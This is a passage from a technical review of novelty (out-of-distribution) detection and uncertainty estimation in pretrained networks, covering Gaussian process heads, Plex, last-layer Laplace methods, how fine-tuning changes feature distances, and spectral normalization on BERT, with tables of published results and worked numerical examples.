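| Heteroscedastic, fine-tuning only | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.827 |
| ViT-Plex | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.831 |

The GP head made almost no difference. However, these tests used low softmax confidence as the novelty score, not the GP's variance or any other direct measure of distance. A well-scaled GP head should still lower confidence on distant inputs, so the lack of improvement is some evidence against the GP head, but its variance might have been a better novelty score.

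The features contained evidence of novelty that the confidence scores missed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, replacing softmax confidence with a density head based on Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.982 on the ordinary backbone, and from 0.927 to 0.975 on the backbone fine-tuned with a GP head. In this test, the density head on ordinary features was far better than the GP head scored by confidence, and fine-tuning with the GP head did not make the features better for the density head.

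Tran and colleagues fine-tuned backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retina scans and measured average accuracy as the classifier rejected its most uncertain cases. The GP head scored 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points below the ordinary head in all four tests. On scans with more severe disease than any in the training data, it scored 93.6%, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary head and 96.9% for the heteroscedastic head.

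On language data, the GP head helped a little. The familiar data were requests to digital assistants, covering about 260 intents. One of the two novel sets contained unrelated requests, and the other contained new intents from familiar domains such as banking. The novelty score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which again does not measure distance directly.

| T5 model | Unrelated requests | New intents |
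|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| GP | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| BatchEnsemble with GP (T5-Plex) | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble with GP | 0.999 | 0.916 |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Adding a GP head improved both the ordinary model and the deep ensemble, but it made BatchEnsemble worse at detecting new intents, even though BatchEnsemble with a GP head ranked best overall across the language tasks. The overall ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose a GP head for novelty detection.

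### Model size and pretraining data in Plex

Larger models were more reliable overall. On a scale from 0 to 100 that averages all the vision measures, ordinary ViTs scored 80.5, 84.5 and 86.9 from smallest to largest. Each of the two larger models also beat an ensemble of four models one size smaller. These ensembles scored 82.9 for the smallest size and 86.4 for the middle size.

Detection of new classes also improved with model size. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the AUROC of ViT-Plex rose from 0.864 to 0.906 to 0.954. With ImageNet and Places365, it rose from 0.773 to 0.801 to 0.831. These figures use softmax confidence after fine-tuning, so they reflect both better features and a better classifier.

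Model size had a different effect in language. Tran and colleagues score the detection of new intents by averaging AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, which drops when many of the flagged requests are familiar. As size increased, this score fell slightly for ordinary T5 models, from 0.710 to 0.706 and 0.692. For T5-Plex, which combines BatchEnsemble and a GP, it rose from 0.689 to 0.716 and 0.781. T5-Plex was thus worse than the ordinary model at the smallest size and clearly better at the largest.

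T5-Plex's advantage did not grow with model size on another language test, which used sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words to decide whether one sentence implies the other. The score rewards deferring the answers most likely to be wrong. From the smallest size to the largest, T5-Plex scored 0.677, 0.871 and 0.876, while the ordinary models scored 0.747, 0.811 and 0.875. The extra components made almost no difference at the largest size.

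More pretraining data helped if training was long enough. Tran and colleagues pretrained models on 300 million or 4 billion JFT images and then fitted a classifier to ten labelled ImageNet images per class. After one million training steps, accuracy was 72.1% with the smaller set and 72.7% with the larger. After four million, it was 73.0% and 74.6%, and doubling the number of steps again on the smaller set did not improve accuracy.

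For novelty detection, the kind of pretraining data sometimes mattered more than the amount. ImageNet-21k is less than a tenth the size of JFT, but the ViT-Plex pretrained on it had a slightly higher AUROC with ImageNet and Places365 (0.842 against 0.831). The difference was larger on backbones that had not been fine-tuned, where using the Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images among CIFAR-100 images gave an AUROC of 0.902 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k but only 0.690 after JFT. The relative Mahalanobis distance narrowed this difference, with AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.821. To explain related results with few labelled examples, Tran and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21k is closer to the test datasets.

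Across the models, the AUROC for detecting new classes had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss on held-out pretraining data. Calibration was the main exception to this pattern. The models also differ in size and architecture, so the correlation does not show that lowering a given model's loss would improve its detection. The AUROC is also computed from softmax confidence, which tends to improve with accuracy on known classes.

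### Gaussian process probes

A GP can also be fitted to a frozen backbone with only a few labelled examples. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) use this method to find out which concepts a pretrained model represents. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether an image shows a rabbit, the probe gives a distribution over the probability of "yes" instead of a single probability.

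The distribution starts as Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. In the experiments, a positive example changes it to Beta(5.1, 0.1) at that example's features, and a negative one to Beta(0.1, 5.1). Two GPs, one for each parameter, spread this evidence to nearby features. Wang and colleagues approximate the Beta distributions in a way that gives an exact formula for the result, so the probe needs no gradient descent.

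The probe can then distinguish two reasons for an answer of 50%. If many similar examples have conflicting labels, the distribution is concentrated near 0.5, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If there are no similar examples, the distribution stays spread out, with most of its weight near 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is epistemic. With CoCa, a backbone trained on images and captions, a probe given one rabbit as a positive example assigned another rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced this to 0.60, which suggests that CoCa places rabbits and dogs fairly close together.

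The kernel is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors after the probe appends a constant 1 to each, multiplied by a fixed variance. It measures angle more than distance. For example, if the only training vector is (3, 0), the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, then the vector (30, 0) has a variance of only 0.16, even though it is 27 units from the training vector, because its cosine similarity is 0.96. The vector (0, 3) is only about 4.2 units away but has a variance of 0.99. A radial kernel with a length-scale of 3 would reverse the order, giving (30, 0) a variance of 1.00 and (0, 3) a variance of 0.88. The probe is therefore distance aware only if novel inputs differ from the training data mainly in direction.

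The probe detected novel inputs as well as the best of several other methods on ResNet-50 and CoCa, in ten tasks built from groups of ImageNet classes. The novel inputs were all uniform random noise, so this is weak evidence that the probe can detect novel natural images. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, possibly because there were fewer examples than features, which made its covariance matrix degenerate. A GP may have an advantage when examples are this scarce, since its prior also covers directions in which the training data do not vary.

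Later proposals use GPs in other parts of pretrained systems. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) puts the random-feature approximation inside the attention step instead of the output layer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses GPs to quantify uncertainty about the meaning of answers from large vision-language models.

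### Last-layer Laplace methods

SNGP's Laplace approximation also works on an ordinary output layer, without random cosine features. The user trains the classifier as usual and then computes

Λ = I + Σ p(1−p)hhᵀ and v = hᵀΛ⁻¹h,

with the backbone's feature vector h in place of φ(h). The trained weights stay the same, so the method can add a variance to a classifier that is already in use. It amounts to a GP whose kernel is the inner product h·h'.

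This kernel limits overconfidence far from the data but does not remove it. In the earlier two-class ReLU network, a gap of 2 between the logits becomes about 20 when the input is ten times farther out. The standard deviation of the gap grows in the same proportion. If it starts at 1, the variance v rises from 1 to 100, and the correction √(1 + πv/8) rises from 1.18 to 6.35. Dividing the gaps by this correction gives 1.69 and 3.15, which correspond to confidences of 0.84 and 0.96. The corrected confidence still rises with distance, but it never exceeds about 0.96.

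The variance v can also be too low for novel inputs with short feature vectors. It is proportional to the squared length of h, so halving that length divides v by four. An entirely black image often produces a short vector and can therefore get a low variance. A constant feature for the bias term adds some variance but does not correct this tendency. A radial kernel would give the same vector a high variance if it lies far from the training vectors.

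### The last layer against the whole network

Last-layer methods treat the backbone as certain, which seems to ignore uncertainty about the features themselves. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested whether this makes the uncertainty estimates worse. They compared the last-layer method with full linearization, which approximates the network as a linear function of all its weights θ around their trained values θ̂:

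f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

J(x) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The resulting GP has the kernel J(x)J(x')ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel. If only the last layer's weights can change, J(x) reduces to the feature vector, and the kernel is again the inner product of features.

Their theory compares the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels in networks with random weights, as the network's width and the number of training inputs grow in proportion. The last-layer kernel had the lower marginal likelihood only when training inputs far outnumbered features. This is common. ImageNet, for example, has about 626 training images for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 features. In experiments with small networks, however, the last-layer kernel started with the lower marginal likelihood but had the higher one by the end of training.

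To compare the methods on larger networks, Wilson and colleagues drew each sample of the weights by adding random noise to the trained weights, then using gradient descent to make the linearized network reproduce the original outputs on the training data. The samples agree on familiar inputs, and disagreement on a new input indicates that the model is uncertain.

The researchers tested both methods on nine regression datasets and on image classifiers trained on four datasets, including ImageNet. One of the image tests used the variance of the softmax output to separate correctly classified images from novel ones. Neither method was consistently better. Deep ensembles gave the strongest results where running them was feasible, which excluded ImageNet.

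The language test used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.842 with full linearization and 0.823 with the last-layer method, a difference smaller than the standard deviation over five runs. Full linearization took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, while the last-layer method took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes. The test included no novel texts, so it provides no evidence about distance awareness.

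Wilson and colleagues infer that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. The experiments do not support a claim this strong, because full linearization also starts from a single trained backbone and considers only small changes to it. The comparison is also relevant to feature collapse. Two inputs with the same last-layer features can differ in earlier layers, and J(x) contains information from those layers, so full linearization could in principle tell them apart. It detected novel images no better, which suggests either that little useful information was lost between the earlier layers and the last, or that ordinary variation in the derivatives obscured it.

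## What fine-tuning does to distances

Fine-tuning changes the feature vectors that a density or GP head measures, so it changes which inputs look unfamiliar. The same kind of tuning can take a detector from near-perfect to mediocre on one type of novel input, and take another from nearly useless to fairly good on a different type.

### How a classification loss moves features

Suppose a softmax layer has a weight vector w_k for each class and gives an input with label y the probabilities p_k. A gradient step of size η pushes the input's feature vector by

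η (w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k) = η Σ_k p_k (w_y − w_k).

The loss pushes each example's features along a combination of differences between class weight vectors, so with K classes the pushes span at most K − 1 dimensions. With two classes, every push lies along the line w₁ − w₂, and the classes move apart along it. If there are 768 features, the loss does not reward preserving differences between examples in the other 767 directions.

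Fine-tuning does not directly penalize differences between inputs that the labels don't need. But all inputs pass through the same layers, so changing those layers to separate the labels can overwrite these differences. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also shrink them.

Fine-tuning can also sharpen distinctions close to the task. A network has to become more sensitive to what the customer wants to tell bank transfer requests from bill payment requests. That sensitivity may help it separate both from a new kind of request, such as a question about a balance.

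### RoBERTa before and after tuning

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared a frozen RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned for ten epochs in three ways. The first used ordinary cross-entropy. The second, task-adaptive pretraining, continued RoBERTa's word-prediction training on the task's texts for three epochs before switching to cross-entropy. The third added to cross-entropy a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart.

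They took one vector per text from the layer before the classifier and computed its Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. The table gives AUROCs for three of their nine tests. In the first, the familiar texts are newsgroup posts on 20 topics (20 Newsgroups) and the novel ones are sentence pairs from RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. The second compares two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. The third splits the classes of one news dataset, NewsCategory, into familiar and novel.

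| Backbone | 20 Newsgroups / RTE, neighbour | 20 Newsgroups / RTE, Mahalanobis | IMDB / SST-2, neighbour | IMDB / SST-2, Mahalanobis | NewsCategory, neighbour | NewsCategory, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.816 | 0.550 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.922 | 0.945 | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.925 | 0.877 |
| Task-adaptive pretraining | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.876 |
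| Supervised contrastive | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.877 |

On RTE, the FPR95, here the share of novel texts accepted, was 0% for the frozen backbone and 24.8% for the best tuned model. For new classes within NewsCategory, every tuned model instead beat the frozen one on both scores. The paper's contrastive and cross-entropy figures for NewsCategory are identical in every column, so one row may be a duplicate, but the tuned models' advantage there doesn't depend on it.

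The frozen backbone may have done well on far shifts partly because the tests were easy. With the Mahalanobis distance, it had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven datasets that Uppaal and colleagues compared with 20 Newsgroups, and 1.2% on the seventh, IMDB. IMDB reviews are long, like many newsgroup posts, while several of the other datasets contain single sentences or short requests. Some of the perfect scores could come from differences in length and format, and a real system might receive novel texts that look more like its training data.

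### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain the reversal by how texts cluster. In the frozen backbone, all texts from a dataset form one tight cluster, whatever their class, and a dataset from another domain forms a separate cluster. Fine-tuning splits the training dataset's cluster into one cluster per class.

On NewsCategory, with the model frozen, the class centres were on average 3.1° apart, while a typical article lay 9.2° from its own centre. The classes therefore overlapped almost completely, and a new class from the same source fell among them. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the centres were 89° apart and a typical article lay 34° from its own. The classes had spread out, but their centres had moved apart by a larger factor, so the spread within a class fell from about three times the distance between classes to 0.4 times. The gap between familiar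 and novel articles in angle to the nearest class centre grew from 0.1° to 12.2°.

The split has the opposite effect on texts from another domain. The tuned model maps an RTE sentence pair into the space between the clusters of the classes the pair most resembles. Suppose a novel text lies 10 units from the centre of a familiar cluster with a radius of 1. If tuning moves it to 4 units from the centre of a class cluster with a radius of 2, the text is two radii away instead of ten.

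Results on images fit the near-shift part of this account, since Fort et al. and Ren et al. both detected new classes better after fine-tuning. Podolskiy et al. likewise got their best results on dialogue requests with a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

### Early stopping and its limits

For far shifts, detection got worse as tuning continued. With RTE as the novel set, the Mahalanobis AUROC of a model given task-adaptive pretraining fell from 0.955 after one epoch of tuning to 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore propose stopping once the classifier is accurate enough. This limits the decline, but even after one epoch the AUROC was below the frozen backbone's 1.000. Detection of new classes in the same domain improved with tuning, so a good stopping point for one kind of shift may be poor for the other.

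Freezing the backbone made classification much less accurate. A linear classifier on frozen features reached only 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A user could instead classify with the tuned backbone and compute novelty scores with both the tuned and frozen backbones, which takes two passes and roughly twice the compute. This would combine the frozen backbone's strength at detecting new domains with the tuned one's strength at detecting new classes. If each score accepts 97.5% of familiar inputs, rejecting every input that either score flags will reject at most 5% of familiar ones.

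### Why a random head distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, give a theory of how tuning damages good features. They study a linear backbone B with a linear head v, so the prediction for x is v·Bx, and train it with squared error. If r_i is the error on training input x_i, a gradient step changes the features of any other input u by an amount proportional to

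Σ_i r_i (x_i·u) v.

Fine-tuning changes the features of the training inputs but not those of an input u orthogonal to all of them, because x_i·u = 0 for every training input x_i. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It starts because a new head is usually random or zero, which makes the early errors large.

In a simple example, each input has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the backbone computes a single feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ and b₂ both starting at 1. The head multiplies h by a weight v, which starts at zero. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so with the original backbone, v = 2 would be right everywhere. The training data contain only inputs with x₂ = 0. Training the backbone and head together in very small steps keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1, so training ends with b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. Their product is 2, which is correct for the training data, but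 b₂ is still 1, so the model outputs 1.25 for the input (0, 1) instead of 2. If the user first trains the head alone, v reaches 2 and the errors vanish, so fine-tuning then leaves the backbone unchanged.

In this example, tuning would also make a novel input harder for a density head to detect. Tuning multiplies the variance of the training features by 2.56, the square of 1.60, but leaves the feature of a novel input (0, s) at s. If the training inputs are centred on zero, the novel input's squared Mahalanobis distance falls to 39% of its earlier value.

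For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove that the error on shifted inputs, L, satisfies

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/||w||) / (1 + ||w||)² − ε ]

at every moment of training. Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted inputs' second-moment matrix, k is the number of features, w is the correct linear function and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features. The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the input directions the backbone uses and those absent from the training data. The starting head v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, where v* is the correct head. A poor starting head makes φ large, and a large ε makes the bound uninformative.

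The proof relies on the head and backbone changing together. To be right about inputs whose features did not change, the model needs a head close to v*. But the head cannot change much without the training inputs' features changing too, and this makes the model wrong about the inputs whose features stayed the same. The bound holds throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping cannot remove the error. If the pretrained features are perfect, fitting the head first gives zero error on shifted inputs throughout fine-tuning, but Kumar and colleagues do not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

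### Accuracy after fitting the head first

They tested the idea on ten shifts, with ResNet-50s and a CLIP vision transformer as backbones. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Early stopping did not help much. Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen backbone, even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, which a user could not do. Full fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone when the shift was very small or the pretrained features were weaker.

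The measured feature changes only partly support the theory. In a test with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the difference was small, probably because real images overlap much more than the perpendicular inputs used in the theory. Fitting the head first cut both movements to about 0.001.

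These experiments measure whether a model still gives the right label, for example "bear" for a polar bear after training on black bears. A novelty detector instead has to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. Distortion could even help with this if fine-tuning moves training features away from novel features that stay in place. The results are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning from a random head moves features unnecessarily, but only indirect evidence about novelty detection.

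### Full tuning and light tuning of CLIP

Fully fine-tuned CLIP models also lose distinctions that the new task doesn't need. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets in turn. After each run, they fitted linear classifiers to the model's features for the other datasets and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers fitted to the original backbone's features. A drop in accuracy shows that fine-tuning has made the classes in those datasets harder to separate.

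Average accuracy on the other datasets fell after each of the ten fine-tuning runs with standard cross-entropy. It fell by 11.1 percentage points after tuning on house numbers and 5.7 after satellite images, but by only 1.6 after CIFAR-10 and 1.3 after ImageNet. The largest drops came from tuning on data that look unlike ordinary photographs. Continuing to train with CLIP's own image-text loss caused similar drops of 10.7 points after house numbers and 6.7 after satellite images.

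Fitting the head first reduced the drop in all ten cases, for example from 5.9 points to 0.9 after tuning on traffic signs. The usual starting head was already a sensible one, built from CLIP's text vectors for the class names. The drop for house numbers was still 8.7 points, but a penalty on feature changes cut it to 0.3. After tuning on ImageNet, larger versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder all dropped less than smaller ones.

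Light tuning can improve CLIP as a novelty detector. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen and used 16 images per class. The prompt-learning methods it tested replace the words "a photo of a" before each class name with trainable vectors. The adapters it tested also compare a new image with stored features of the training images. A novel image should then have a low cosine similarity to every class.

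With Caltech-101, a set of varied object photographs, as the familiar data, untuned CLIP had an average FPR95 of 38.0% over four novel sets, compared with 5.9% for the best prompt method. Passing the similarities through a softmax with a suitable temperature narrowed the gap, giving 15.3% for untuned CLIP and 5.0% for the best prompt method. An adapter that needed no training reached 6.2% on the softmax score, so much of the gain may come from having example images rather than from tuning.

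The image encoder did not change, so these results provide little evidence about full fine-tuning. Tuning mostly moved the reference points for the familiar classes, typically by a few degrees. A Mahalanobis head on the image features did much worse, with an FPR95 of 46.3%. Ming and Li attribute this to non-Gaussian features and too few examples. With about 1,600 training images and 768 features, a shared covariance matrix is invertible but poorly estimated.

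### Low-rank adapters on language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tunes a network while freezing its original weights. It adds to a weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes (W + UV)x. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. If two inputs to the layer differ by δ, their outputs differ by

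Wδ + UVδ.

V maps all but 16 independent directions to zero, so a difference confined to the other 4,080 passes through the layer exactly as it did before tuning. This limits how many directions tuning can alter in one layer, but not how much it can alter them. UV could cancel W along an important direction, and the nonlinear steps between layers can spread the effect.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B to generate each class name as text. The table below gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance computed on the last token's vector. The first two rows show far shifts, where the novel texts come from other datasets. In the last two, the novel texts come from a held-out half of the intents in a single domain.

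| Familiar data | Frozen | Tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Banking requests | 0.896 | 0.958 |
| Travel requests | 0.895 | 0.980 |

Fine-tuning helped the detector catch new intents, as it did for RoBERTa on new classes, but this time it hardly affected far shifts. At the usual threshold, the share of novel travel requests that the detector accepted fell from 68.0% to 4.5%.

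LoRA may not be what preserved detection, because the experiment did not compare it with full fine-tuning. On SST-2, Liu and colleagues found that training the model to write the class name preserved detection better than training a new classification layer. They point out that the class clusters stayed well away from the novel texts. The theory of Kumar and colleagues suggests a further reason, since a model that writes class names keeps its pretrained output layer instead of starting with a random one. Very long training could still harm detection, mainly for scores based on class probabilities.

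With few examples, the choice of score mattered more than tuning. After tuning on one banking request per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because one example gives no information about the spread within a class. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.905. With five examples per class, the AUROC was 0.863 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.962 for cosine similarity.

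LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023. Current chat models usually go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning before a user adapts them, and these results do not show how those stages affect distances.

### Checking whether distances survived

The simplest check is to measure how far each feature vector moves during tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues average the squared movement over a dataset, using vectors from several layers, and find that larger movements go with larger losses on other tasks. But the size of the movement doesn't determine how the distances between inputs change. Suppose two inputs have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If tuning changes them to (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each has a squared movement of 4, but the distance between them stays the same. If tuning moves both to (0.5, 0.5), the squared movement is only 0.5 each, but the two inputs now have identical features.

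A more direct check compares distances between pairs. If h₀ is the backbone before tuning and h₁ the backbone after it, compute

ρ(x, x') = ||h₁(x) − h₁(x')|| / ||h₀(x) − h₀(x')||

for many pairs and divide by the median ratio, which removes a general change of scale. In the example, ρ is 1 for the harmless change and 0 for the collapse. Low ratios between inputs of one class are to be expected, but low ratios between familiar inputs and unlabelled inputs from elsewhere are a warning. Standardizing both sets of features first keeps an outlier dimension from dominating the result. The check takes the pretrained distances as its reference, so it cannot reveal a distinction that pretraining had already lost.

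Linear classifiers on other datasets test whether particular distinctions survive fine-tuning, though a classifier can use a difference too small for a distance head to detect. The angles that Uppaal and colleagues measured show whether the classes still share one cluster. Neither replaces a detection test. That test should include both a dataset from another domain and some classes held out of fine-tuning, since detection can improve for one and get worse for the other.

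For each test, the user has to refit the head to the tuned features, because the old class means and covariances no longer apply and a GP's old length-scale may be far too short or too long. The test also needs repeating after later changes to the weights. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights of a frozen LLaMA-7B to 8 bits to save memory, its Mahalanobis AUROC on SST-2 fell from 0.991 to 0.955.

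## Distance-preserving constraints on pretrained transformers

A user can constrain fine-tuning to preserve distances instead of checking afterward whether it did. SNGP does this with spectral normalization, which limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances. The argument for this limit relies on properties that transformers lack, and imposing it on a pretrained network can change the features it is meant to protect.

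### What the cap guarantees

SNGP needs residual blocks, which add a learned function g(x) to their input x. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, it can cancel at most that fraction of the difference between two inputs. A network h with L such blocks therefore satisfies

(1 − α)^L · ||x − x'|| ≤ ||h(x) − h(x')|| ≤ (1 + α)^L · ||x − x'||.

BERT-base has 12 layers with two residual blocks each, so L would be 24. With α = 0.05, the network could shrink a distance to 0.29 times its original size or stretch it to 3.2 times. With α = 0.5, the limits are about 0.00000006 and 17,000 times, so they rule out almost nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very strict cap pushes a network towards copying its input, so they treat the cap as a setting to tune.

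The guarantee applies to surface distance, such as the distance between word vectors, not distance in meaning. Liu and colleagues prove a weaker version for meaning. If two sentences differ ten times as much in meaning as on the surface, the lower limit for that pair falls to a tenth of its value.

Liu and colleagues contrast spectral normalization with pretraining, from which a network can learn which differences between inputs matter. Spectral normalization treats every direction alike, but it covers all inputs and needs no outside data. They expect the two to complement each other.

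### Rescaling pretrained weights

During training, spectral normalization repeatedly estimates the largest singular value λ of each weight matrix W. If λ exceeds the cap c, it replaces W with (c/λ)W. Unlike weights trained from scratch under this cap, a pretrained matrix may already have a λ far above c.

If the largest singular value of a weight matrix is 10 and the cap is 1, the first step divides the whole matrix by 10, shrinking even the directions that were already below the cap. If this happens to both the query and key matrices of an attention layer, the attention scores shrink 100-fold. A token whose score was 5 higher than another's then gets 1.05 times as much weight instead of 148 times. The network no longer computes what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning has to repair it with far less data than pretraining used.

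A cap of 10 would not change these weights at first and would only stop them from growing. But g could then stretch distances by more than a factor of 1, so the lower limit would no longer hold.

Capping the change to the weights might suit a pretrained network better. If tuning replaces W with W + U and the largest singular value of U is at most c, then for two inputs to the layer that differ by δ, the difference between their outputs changes by at most c·||δ||. This limits how far the layer's output distances can move from their pretrained values for the same inputs, although small changes can still add up over many layers. The experiments below do not test this variant.

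### Why attention has no global bound

Capping the norms of the weight matrices does not limit the factor by which self-attention can stretch distances between inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this factor has no upper bound for ordinary dot-product attention.

Their proof is short when each token is a single number. Token i receives a weighted average of all the tokens,

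f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j,

where the weights P_ij come from a softmax over a·x_i·x_j. If x_i = 0, every score is zero and all N tokens get equal weight. The rate at which f_i changes with x_i is then

a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the rate. For example, if a = 1 and three tokens have values 0, s and −s, the first token's output changes at a rate of 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and about 6,667 when s = 100. A slight change to the first token shifts attention from one distant token towards the other, and the farther apart they are, the more the output moves. Spectral normalization can reduce a, but the rate still grows with the square of s.

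This result concerns excessive stretching, but it matters for collapse because the lower bound for a residual block depends on an upper bound for g. Without that upper bound, the proof fails, though inputs do not necessarily merge.

Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which computes scores from the negative squared distance between a query and a key, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In a simplified version of the example, the rates for s = 1, 10 and 100 become 1.4, 1 and 1. The full method also requires identical query and key matrices, which pretrained transformers generally don't have. Its bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested the method on language modelling, not on novelty detection.

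### Layer normalization and scale

Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant. With γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε, both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The inputs are 33.7 apart and the outputs are identical, so no lower limit above zero can hold for all inputs.

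BERT applies layer normalization after adding a block's input to its output, so the skip connection cannot preserve the input's scale. Many newer transformers normalize only inside the block, which preserves the scale along the skip connection, but they usually normalize once more before the head.

Small vectors have the opposite problem. If ε is negligible, (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) end up 1,000 times farther apart than they started. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, show that ε limits the stretching to a factor of N·max|γ|/√ε for N features. With 768 features, γ = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the limit is 768,000, which is too large to be useful in practice.

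Normalization does keep the inputs to attention bounded. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a normalized vector of 768 features has a length of at most about 27.7. Attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects explicit bounds for this case. These bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. In the three-token example, s = 27.7 would still give a rate of about 512.

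### SNGP on BERT

Despite these gaps in the theory, SNGP improved a pretrained transformer. Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the CLINC dataset's 150 intents, used 1,500 requests outside those intents as novel inputs, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They describe spectral normalization as a cap on the hidden weight matrices. The ablation turns it on or off without comparing layers, so it doesn't show whether the attention matrices or the other matrices matter more.

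| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| GP head only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten plain models | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.973 |

The GP head raised AUROC by 0.044 without the constraint and by 0.047 with it. The constraint raised AUROC by 0.025 without the head and by 0.028 with it. The head therefore accounts for a little over three-fifths of the total gain of 0.072. The constraint's contribution is unlikely to be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues report a spread of only 0.01 for the two models with a GP head.

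On other measures, the effects of the two changes are harder to separate. Adding either the constraint or the GP head alone made calibration worse, but adding both improved it. The constraint alone also lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.757 to 0.733, but with a GP head it raised this area from 0.831 to 0.880. Tuning may explain some of this, because Liu and colleagues choose both SNGP's cap and its GP variance on held-out data.

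The same ablation on other networks gives these AUROCs. None of these networks was pretrained.

| Familiar / novel data | Plain | Constraint only | GP head only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA / later-discovered bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
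| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |

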